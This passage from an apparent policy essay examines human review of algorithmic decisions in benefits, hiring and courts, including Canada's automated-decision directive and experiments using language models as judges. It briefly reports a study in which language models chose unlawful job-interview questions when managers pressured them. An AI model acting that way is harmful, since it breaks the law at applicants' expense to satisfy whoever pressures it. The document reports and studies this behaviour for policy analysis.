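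Extra information helps reviewers only if they know how to use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm they could override. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, and others made worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people who had an address in another state, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date.

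A recruiter who read the accountant's application with the same care could well rescue it. But none of these studies found reviewers who worked out from individual files that the software disadvantaged a whole group. Reviewers in Denmark and Pennsylvania reduced disparities by judging people more carefully, without having to identify the cause.

Researchers also don't know how long good review lasts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Over time, a reviewer might learn when to distrust the software, stop reading its warnings, or come to accept all of its output. The judges in Virginia used the scores less over the years. Recruiters have less time per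 decision than judges and much longer lists, and a month of sensible-looking rankings could easily lead them to rely on the software more. Wilson's participants saw at most three sets of recommendations in the experiment.

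## Organising human review so that it can correct decisions

Laws that rely on human reviewers usually focus more on whether a person must be involved than on what that person needs to do the job well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, including statutes, official guidance and documents about risk scores in American courts and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion to depart from the software's output. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, because a person with discretion may still approve whatever the software produces.

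Green argues that all three approaches ask people to do something they mostly can't. A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing where a person already signs off, as in most courts and child-protection offices. Discretion often makes matters worse, and he cites American judges whose departures from risk scores disadvantaged Black defendants. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Policies on "meaningful" review depend on the reviewer understanding the software, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

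He also thinks the task is badly conceived. Agencies tend to buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. In *Green*, a news item from his university, Hindi (2025) quotes him asking why people who are poor at making such predictions would be good at evaluating them. This is a strong objection to having people review pure predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It is weaker where the reviewer has information the software lacks. A caseworker with a claimant's payslips can see that the software misread a date, even if she could not match its overall accuracy.

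Green also argues that human review makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame to the reviewer when the tool fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief, who disciplined two of them, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system in a city with a large Black population.

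### Testing the reviewers before adopting the tool

Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate the technology becomes. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the tool has performed in rigorous tests. The tool's role should be smaller the more judgement the decision needs and the less trustworthy the tool is.

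If the agency still wants people and software to work together, it has to show that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish its evidence and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. He models this process on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's consent.

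This rightly requires agencies to justify the software before they use it. In Detroit, someone would have had to defend a 96% error rate to elected councillors before an officer relied on a match. But when there is no good evidence for combining people and software, Green would usually let people decide alone, without asking for the same proof that they decide fairly. Yet he cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants. A fairer test would compare staff alone, software alone and the two together. His proposal also suits a city better than the accountant's employer, which could test its recruiters in the same way but has no council to answer to.

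Green opposes getting rid of reviewers, although his evidence could be read as a reason to do so, because the software's errors would then go uncorrected. He acknowledges that child-protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. Lee and colleagues found that admissions officers weren't swayed by arbitrary differences between scores, but they warn that this is not a general endorsement of human review. Whether reviewers do more good than harm probably depends a great deal on how an organisation sets up their work.

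### Which systems need a person: Canada's four levels

Reviewers cannot read every file closely, so an organisation has to decide where to use them. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, advises that oversight be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust procedures where a decision could seriously affect people's rights.

Canada's federal government has a detailed system for organising human review. Before a department uses software to make or support administrative decisions, it completes a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and the percentage score places the software at one of four levels. Before it was amended in 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these consequences for each level:

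| Level | Score | Role of people in each decision | Training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software may decide without direct human involvement | None required | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Software may decide without direct human involvement | Documentation only | None required |
| III | 51–75% | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Courses | Head of the department |
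| IV | 76–100% | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive doesn't share one weakness of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid its requirements by adding a reviewer. The directive also treats assessing a system separately from reviewing individual cases. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must examine every system at Level II or above. At Level II, an expert may therefore have examined the software even though nobody reads the individual claims.

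The scoring is easier to criticise. Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That moves the system to Level II, where a human decision is no longer required. Good precautions may justify that, but some of them, such as consulting people and keeping an audit trail, don't replace somebody reading a claim. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer.

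At Levels III and IV, the Canadian directive assumes that human reviewers can catch the software's mistakes, which Green disputes. When he surveyed the policies, none required anyone to test whether people could work well with the software before an agency adopted it. Canada required an officer to make the final decision, but it didn't require the department to find out how many mistakes the officer would catch.

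### Which files a person reads

Canada's levels apply to whole systems, but an agency can also choose individual files for review within a system. Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit claims a week and 40 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer needs 15 minutes per file and notices half of the wrong refusals she sees. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct refusals.

The agency could have reviewers read all 1,000 files, or it could use a second program to flag the 200 refusals most likely to be wrong. In this example, those 200 include 30 of the 40 errors.

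| | No review | Review all 1,000 | Review 200 flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong refusals left | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Correct refusals overturned by mistake | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 39 | 28 |

Reviewing everything costs five times as much and corrects only five more wrong refusals. It also barely reduces the total number of wrong decisions, because the reviewers spend most of their time on correct refusals, and even a small error rate across 960 files creates enough new mistakes to offset most of the corrections. A conscientious team could therefore confirm Green's doubts about review, even though it corrects half of the mistakes it was hired to find.

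The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad, but the total counts them equally. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a mistaken approval costs the agency some money. On these figures, leaving aside the extra 200 hours, reviewing everything does less harm if a wrong refusal is more than about three times as bad as a mistaken approval. For the accountant's employer, a mistaken override only means interviewing a weaker candidate, so it could tolerate many of them. An agency should state openly how it weighs the two mistakes, because which form of review looks better depends on that weighting.

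The agency could also spend all 250 hours on the flagged files, or 75 minutes per file. If the extra time raised the share of errors that reviewers notice from 50% to 80%, they would correct 24 wrong refusals, more than they would by reading every file quickly.

### When the flag is biased

The case for flagging depends on whose errors the flag finds. Suppose the 1,000 refusals divide equally between people born in the country and immigrants, with 20 wrong refusals in each group. The flag picks out all 20 errors among the native-born but only 10 among the immigrants. If reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they read in each group, they correct 10 for the native-born and 5 for immigrants. That leaves 10 native-born claimants and 15 immigrants wrongly refused. If the reviewers had read all 1,000 files, 10 people in each group would have remained wrongly refused.

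Engineers can easily build such a flag by accident. If they train it on past complaints, its examples will leave out immigrants who don't know the appeal procedure. If it selects cases in which the software reported low confidence, it will miss any group for which the software makes errors with high confidence. The Dutch tax administration's fraud model caused a related injustice by sending too many foreign parents' files for checking, whereas this kind of flag harms people whose files are never checked.

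A random sample of the unflagged files would reveal the problem. If reviewers also read 50 of these files a week, which would take 12.5 hours, in a year they would see about 32 wrong refusals and notice 16, all involving immigrants. They would also overturn about 51 correct refusals by mistake, so someone more experienced would have to reread the 67 or so overturned refusals to find the real errors. At an hour each, that would take less than two weeks' work a year.

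### What the reviewer sees, and when

One of the better-supported ideas is to have reviewers reach a preliminary verdict before they see the software's. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to do this improved how they worked with algorithms. It probably helps because reviewers have to look for evidence themselves, and the software's answer can't influence how they read the case. But the laboratory study of reoffending predictions suggested that people who have already committed to a verdict may ignore good advice as well as bad.

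This method also takes longer, which matters little if the reviewer was going to read the full file anyway. An employer that uses a ranking to save reading time could try the method on a sample to see how often its recruiters' judgments match the software's ranking when neither has influenced the other.

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is discouraging. Green cites one experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more after reading explanations that had nothing to do with how it worked, and another in which seeing inside a model made people worse at catching its errors. Seeing a score can also change people's priorities. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave the risk of reoffending more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score.

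Reviewers still need to know something about the software. The Dutch tax officials who received files with no reason for the flag could hardly correct it. A benefits reviewer probably most needs the claimant's own documents and the facts that led to the refusal, stated so that she can check them. For example, "the software recorded no earnings in March" is more useful than a chart of the ten most influential variables. The Dutch data protection authority gave similar advice in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm did not use.

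### Time, training and authority

Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, and the Danish recruiters' results seemed to worsen in busy months. These observations suggest that time matters, but they don't show whether 15 minutes per file is enough. An agency could test this by randomly assigning files to reviewers who have either 15 or 30 minutes for each, then comparing how many errors each group notices.

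In the studies Green cites, training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it, even when the trainers explicitly told people to verify the machine's output. The subject of the training may also matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who know the field, such as a caseworker who knows benefits law, from those trained to detect failures in AI. The caseworker is more likely to notice that a refusal makes no sense for a particular claimant, while someone who knows the software may realise that it has misread every payslip from the same employer. An agency could teach each of them some of the other's work, or have them meet regularly.

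Authority is necessary, but Green points out that judges have always had it and have often used it badly. Formal authority can also mean little in practice. If a reviewer has to write a justification and get her supervisor's signature to overturn a refusal, but can uphold one with a click, she has a reason to uphold the doubtful ones. The Allegheny County workers overcame this obstacle, but others may not. An agency could make the two choices equally demanding by also asking for reasons when a reviewer upholds a refusal, or at least for a random share of those cases.

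Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the organisation must deliberately assign oversight to particular people and give them time and clear responsibilities. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This describes the Detroit officers fairly well, and it would also describe a benefits reviewer whose manager counted her overrides against her.

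### Second opinions and planted errors

A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on how disagreements are resolved. Suppose two reviewers independently read each of the 200 flagged files, which takes 100 hours. If either can overturn a refusal alone, they correct about 22 of the 30 errors, which is more than one reviewer would find by reading all 1,000 files, but they also make about seven mistaken overrides. If both must agree, they make almost no mistaken overrides but correct only seven or eight errors.

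Requiring a supervisor's signature works like the second rule. It protects the agency's budget but harms claimants, unless the supervisor finds an error more easily after someone has pointed it out, which seems likely. Green lists supervisor approval and written reasons among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. The figures for two readers also depend on the readers missing different errors. If both see the same low score before they start, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

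All these calculations require the share of errors that reviewers notice, which agencies rarely know. An override log contains only the mistakes that reviewers caught. The agency can measure the share noticed by planting invented claims that the software appears to have wrongly refused. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

Planted claims can also reveal selective override. Suppose the agency plants 200 claims in a year, half with women's names and half with men's, with the same errors in both halves. If reviewers correct 60 of the men's claims and 40 of the women's, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (z is 2.8). Differences between the claimants can't explain it either, because the two sets of claims are identical except for the names. Logs of real cases don't provide such clear evidence. However, the agency can only plant errors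 that its staff have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

### Someone to watch the totals

So far, a wrong refusal has meant one in which the software misapplied the agency's rules, but indirect discrimination can come from a rule that the software applies perfectly. Suppose the agency pays a benefit only to people with twelve unbroken months of work, and 300 of the 1,000 weekly refusals follow from this rule, 210 of them affecting women. A flawless reviewer would correct all 40 errors but uphold all 300 of these refusals, as her job requires, because each claimant did have a gap in work.

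She also has little basis for suspecting the rule, because she never sees the approvals and can't tell whether women simply made 70% of all claims. Someone else therefore has to watch the totals. Gaube and colleagues separate "real-time" oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from "systemic" oversight, in which someone follows results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They give fairness between groups as an example of what to monitor across many decisions. A third kind, "compliance" oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

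At the benefits agency, the corresponding people would be the case reviewer, an analyst who compares groups, and an expert assessor who can judge whether the twelve-month rule is lawful. They can't easily do one another's work. The analyst doesn't know that a particular claimant's gap was a clerical error, and the reviewer can't calculate an impact ratio from her own case files. Neither is likely to know whether a court would accept the agency's reason for the rule.

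### From override records to an expert assessor

The reviewers' records are useful to the analyst because, unlike the totals, they contain informed opinions about why a decision was wrong. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes ways of monitoring how experts use AI, suggests tracking overrides by type of case. If loan officers keep rejecting the software's advice on applicants who were once bankrupt, the lender should examine how it handles those applicants in general. Each record therefore needs the type of case, the software's output, the reviewer's decision and a reason more specific than "disagreed with score".

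Override rates are easy to misread, so the analyst has to check what lies behind them.

| Pattern in the records | Possible explanations | A way to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Many overrides in one type of case | The software handles these cases badly, or reviewers are too lenient in them | A second reader judges a sample without seeing either verdict |
| Hardly any overrides | The software is accurate, or reviewers accept whatever it produces | Planted errors |
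| More overrides in men's favour | The software makes more mistakes about men, or reviewers favour them | Identical planted claims with men's and women's names |
| Few overrides but a large gap between groups | A rule that reviewers apply correctly disadvantages one group, or the groups differ in some relevant way | An expert assessor examines the rule and the comparison |

Draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have required departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* reports that the amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

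People outside government still can't see much of this. In November 2025 Canada published a register of its AI systems, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found that it described what the tools could do but obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty people need to operate them. The government calls the register an early version, assembled from existing documents, so the gaps may partly reflect haste. But an equality body wanting to know whether officers ever overrule a particular system would have to ask the department.

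At the benefits agency, the analyst should send the expert assessor the reviewers' notes along with the disparity figure. Suppose reviewers have upheld the refusals under the twelve-month rule but written in dozens of files that the claimant had been on maternity leave. Those notes suggest why women do worse in the totals. The assessor can then ask what the rule is for and have an engineer test a version that ignores maternity leave. Someone also has to decide in advance who may suspend the rule during the assessment, because the agency refuses another 300 people under it every week.

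If she concludes that the rule is unlawful, changing it helps only future claimants. After six months, about 7,800 people have been refused under it, and most of them will never have asked for a review. The agency can find them and reopen their claims if it has recorded the reason for each refusal.

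## Whether more capable AI could make the legal judgement itself

The benefits agency needs an expert assessor because no disparity figure can establish whether its twelve-month rule is lawful. A current language model could attempt that judgement by reading the claimants' files and the agency's reasons, applying a loose legal standard, and writing an opinion. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2020 that courts give programmers no general rules to encode, but they had in mind software that needs such rules, and a language model doesn't. They also argued that only courts and regulators have the authority to settle these questions, which does not depend on what software can do.

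Among US federal judges who use AI, fewer than 5% have so far used it to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. AI decision-making may spread faster in private disputes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions an AI platform from the American Arbitration Association, one of several marketed as making rulings much cheaper.

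### Language models as judges in experiments

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either a remorseful Croat or a Serb who had publicly ridiculed the court. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent supported upholding the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, compared with about 91% of the students and 40% of the judges. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Because ethnicity and remorse changed together, the experiment can't show which influenced the judges.

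Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger is seriously injured in a car crash, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. The judge must decide which of two states' laws applies, and one of them caps such damages at $250,000. In half the versions, a firm rule selects the state where the crash happened. In the other half, a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both people lived.

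| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law as the designers read it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed the firm rule 77% of the time and the looser standard 45% of the time. Many also seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% applied it, whereas 46% would have done so under the designers' reading. They had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard allowed only one answer. If it allowed two, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score on those versions means only that it always read the standard as the designers did. European discrimination law consists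 largely of such standards.

A European test comes closer to the question of whether an employer can justify its rule. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether a restriction was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary. GPT-5.4 went through nearly all the right steps, even without instructions. Its predictions matched the court's rulings in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) similarly concluded that conventional measures overstated how well four leading models predicted US Supreme Court decisions.

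The human markers found GPT-5.4 weakest on necessity. In a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 missed the practical point, which the court accepted, that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages. A judge would need similar practical sense to decide whether the accountant's employer could have used an accounting test. The law students who marked the reasoning gave it between 4 and 4.5 out of 5 on average for comprehensiveness, so Raina and colleagues' description of it as "substantively shallow" fits the worst answers better than the typical one. Unlike the court, GPT-5.4 had not seen the parties' arguments.

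AI companies have released stronger models since these experiments, so the scores may well understate what AI can do now. But in all the experiments somebody else had already established the facts, whereas the accountant's case would begin with a dispute about them.

### Tests on discrimination law

None of those cases was a discrimination claim, and the tests that come closer don't require a full ruling. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) covers the UK's employment tribunals, which hear discrimination claims among other workplace disputes. Two doctoral researchers in employment law read the facts and claims of 1,371 cases and predicted the outcomes. Their average scores were between 0.67 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. If specialists' predictions differ from tribunals' decisions this often, a model's answer that differs from a tribunal's may be a mistake or a defensible answer in a close case.

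*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) includes questions about when American law permits an organisation to treat groups differently. In one, a synagogue is hiring an executive director, and the two groups are Presbyterians and Reform Jews. A lawyer can look up the exceptions for religious employers, but not whether the accountant's employer must accept three fewer good accountants in every hundred.

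A model that knows the law may also still break it. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 models choose job interview questions from a bank of 200, some of them unlawful under US federal law. Over roughly 100,000 trials, the models generally avoided the unlawful questions when the context put no pressure on them to ask them. Under pressure they chose many more, and an explicit instruction to obey the law reduced the violations but did not end them. An AI assessor working for the accountant's employer would face similar pressure from managers who want to keep their software. The company's lawyer faces that pressure too, but unlike the AI, she could lose her professional licence for giving in to it.

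A court also hears arguments from two sides, and the company can usually afford the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a judge must be open to persuasion without siding with the more skilful lawyer. Research they review suggests that larger models and those that reason at length are harder to persuade, but most of it involved a single persuader and no legal dispute. Resistance to persuasion would protect the accountant from the company's clever lawyers, but it would also make it harder for her side to correct a model that started with the wrong view of career gaps.

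### How models' decisions vary with protected characteristics

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. On average, these changes altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases. In the main test, 14 of 15 models showed more systematic effects than chance would explain, and traits such as sex and ethnicity mattered more than other facts. The effects tended to match patterns researchers have found in real courts, including lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people registered as rural residents.

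The models that came closest to the real prison sentences also tended to be the most biased, which is a reason to avoid training an AI judge to imitate human judges. However, most of the models were small or medium-sized, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so these results are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

Newer models can be biased in the opposite direction from older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to interview applicants for real job advertisements, using pairs of profiles that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured distinctively white names over distinctively Black ones by 2.1 percentage points, and men over women by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3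 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap in either test. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for that. Even so, an employer could clearly change which group it disadvantages by switching models.

Those are case decisions, and a model that prefers women's applications might still assess a discrimination claim correctly. Someone could check this by giving a model the accountant's claim 100 times, then 100 more times with the sexes reversed, so that a man sues over a ranking that put 65 men and 35 women in the lower half. The law protects both sexes, so the results should match. If the model upheld the woman's claim 90 times and the man's 70 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation (z = 3.5).

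### The case for more automation

That test would not work on a judge, because she would remember the first claim when she heard the second. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) make a similar point in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A manager who rejects a female applicant may hide his reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the goal its designers chose, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes. Their argument depends on the law requiring organisations to keep the necessary records and open them to investigators.

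Gao and colleagues show how easy such testing has become. They obtained about 48,000 decisions from each model for the comparison by race alone, whereas the earlier experiment on large American companies used 83,000 invented applications. This argument would still hold if an AI matched the best judges, because it depends on access to the system, not on the system's skill. The accountant has no such access, and the vendor might have replaced the model by the time her case reached court.

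The more familiar argument for automation is that people decide badly. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several models with judges' average sentence. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own were. The paper presents this as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges.

The judges' average sentence is a poor guide to accuracy if they share a bias. Suppose three judges would give a man 10, 15 and 35 months, but each adds six months because of his ethnicity. They then give him 16, 21 and 41 months, an average of 26. A model that answered 26 would be closer to that average than any of the judges, but its answer would still include the extra six months.

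With a better standard of comparison, the argument gets stronger as AI improves, because few people get the best judges. The accountant's complaint will probably go no further than a company lawyer, if it gets that far. An AI as good as the best judges could give her a reliable opinion before she decided whether to sue. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that human flaws don't by themselves justify automation, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a serious objection to current systems, but an AI that matched the best judges would weigh those considerations as well as they do. The objection would then need a basis other than the quality of the decision.

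Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether people should have a general right to have a human decide. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds every proposed justification inadequate and suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. *The right to human decision*, however, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the many governments that have endorsed some version of the right. Shany (2023) asks whether such a right fits the way international law has justified new human rights.

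Huq is persuasive about the quality of decisions. A right to a human decision would not have helped the accountant if the human was a recruiter who overrides the software mainly in men's favour. An AI that matched the best judges would strengthen his argument further, at least against people who want a human because they expect a better decision.

### The case for keeping people

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends human judgement by appeal to *individual justice*, the idea that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A ranking model that has learned to mark down career gaps will mark down the accountant's, whatever her reasons for it. Binns argues that only a human can give her case individual attention.

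Language models weaken this contrast. A model can read that she has nine years' experience and took three years off to look after a child, even if no designer planned for that explanation. It learned from earlier texts, as judges learn from earlier cases. If individual justice means careful attention to someone's circumstances, an AI that matched the best judges would provide it. If it means that another person must consider her and take responsibility for refusing her, no improvement in AI would be enough. In either case, individual justice matters more for deciding individual cases than for assessing indirect discrimination.

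The argument from democratic authority holds up better against more capable AI. The best judges could understand everything about the accountant's case and still disagree about whether equal treatment is worth three good accountants in every hundred, so an AI could not agree with them all. Whoever trained or selected it would choose one defensible answer for everyone with a similar claim. A judge who consults a model also chooses the model and words the question. These choices are a good reason to agree with *Against AI Jurisprudence*, in which Pruss and Allen reject the idea that language models make judging more objective.

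Voters have some influence over judges through the politicians who appoint them. Posner and Saran doubt that people would accept a machine they could not influence in that way. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A parliament could give an AI formal authority by passing a law that made its rulings binding. But the parliament would then need some way to change the AI's approach when the public objected, and until it had one, the developers would hold much of the power that judges hold now.

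Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring a human to decide every case. The law can hold a company responsible for what its software does, and having a human sign off sometimes only shifts the blame to that person, as happened to the police officers in Detroit. However good AI became, someone would still have to answer for its mistakes and have the power to correct them, but that person wouldn't need to make each decision.

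Critics add that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Raina and colleagues could examine only the final text from GPT-5.4, which generated more hidden reasoning than it returned. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to judges, since those in the war crimes experiment left sympathy out of their stated reasons. With a model, an outsider who has access can at least change a fact and run the case again.

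Relying on one model also risks repeating the same error across many cases. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car crash experiment because it got every version with the loose standard right and every version with the firm rule wrong. If individual judges had made the same number of mistakes at random, each claimant would have had an even chance of a correct decision. With GPT-4.1, every claimant whose case fell under the firm rule would have received the wrong decision, and an appeal to the same model would probably have confirmed it.

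Better AI makes such errors rarer without making them independent of one another. A model might misjudge only one legal question in fifty, but if that question is how to treat career breaks, it will misjudge the claim of every woman who raises it. Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. Raina and colleagues had three models from different companies mark GPT-5.4's reasoning, and their marks agreed with one another more than with the law students' marks. (The students' exact marks agreed so little among themselves that no model could have matched them closely.)

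People can also repeat an error for years, as the Dutch tax administration did with childcare benefits, and a uniform error in software is quick to correct once someone notices it. The argument about uniform errors would still apply to an AI that matched the best judges, but mainly as a reason to let people appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same model.

### Sharing the work between AI and people

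Nevada has planned to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

A referee can't read a hearing transcript in five minutes, let alone form her own view of it. The department would also investigate every case in which she departed from the recommendation. That could reveal faults in the software, but it would give her a reason to accept the recommendation unless the department also checked some of the cases in which she agreed.

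It would probably be better for the company's equality lawyer to write her assessment of the ranking first, and for an AI to then look for weaknesses in it. If she accepted the credit for unbroken employment, for example, the AI might point out that the company could find just as many good accountants by counting total years of work. She would have to answer each point in writing before anyone relied on her conclusion.

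This arrangement needs testing too. The lawyer might stick to her first answer, as people did when predicting reoffending, and her written replies might only give better excuses for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool that outperforms judges on its own can still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. Colorado's reported ban on AI assistance would probably prevent this kind of challenge when a rejected applicant asks for a human review, though it does not seem to cover a lawyer's assessment of the ranking as a whole.

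AI could also prepare the evidence by calculating the disparity for all 200 applicants and again for certificate holders, explaining what each comparison assumes, and drafting the best argument for each side. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 study in which GPT-4o predicted case outcomes accurately after reading AI-written arguments for both parties, and more accurately still when a second model rated the arguments' reliability. If she had the data, the accountant could use such a tool as easily as the company could, which would reduce the advantage of the side that can afford the better statistician. Somebody would need to check the sources, because courts have already penalised lawyers for AI-generated filings that cited invented cases.

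AI may help most with rankings that no expert now examines. A regulator with access to employers' records could have an AI assess thousands of rankings and use the results to decide which companies to investigate. A company flagged by mistake would lose some time and have to pay legal fees. If the AI missed a case, applicants would be no worse off than they are now, provided that the regulator never treated the lack of a flag as proof that a ranking was lawful.
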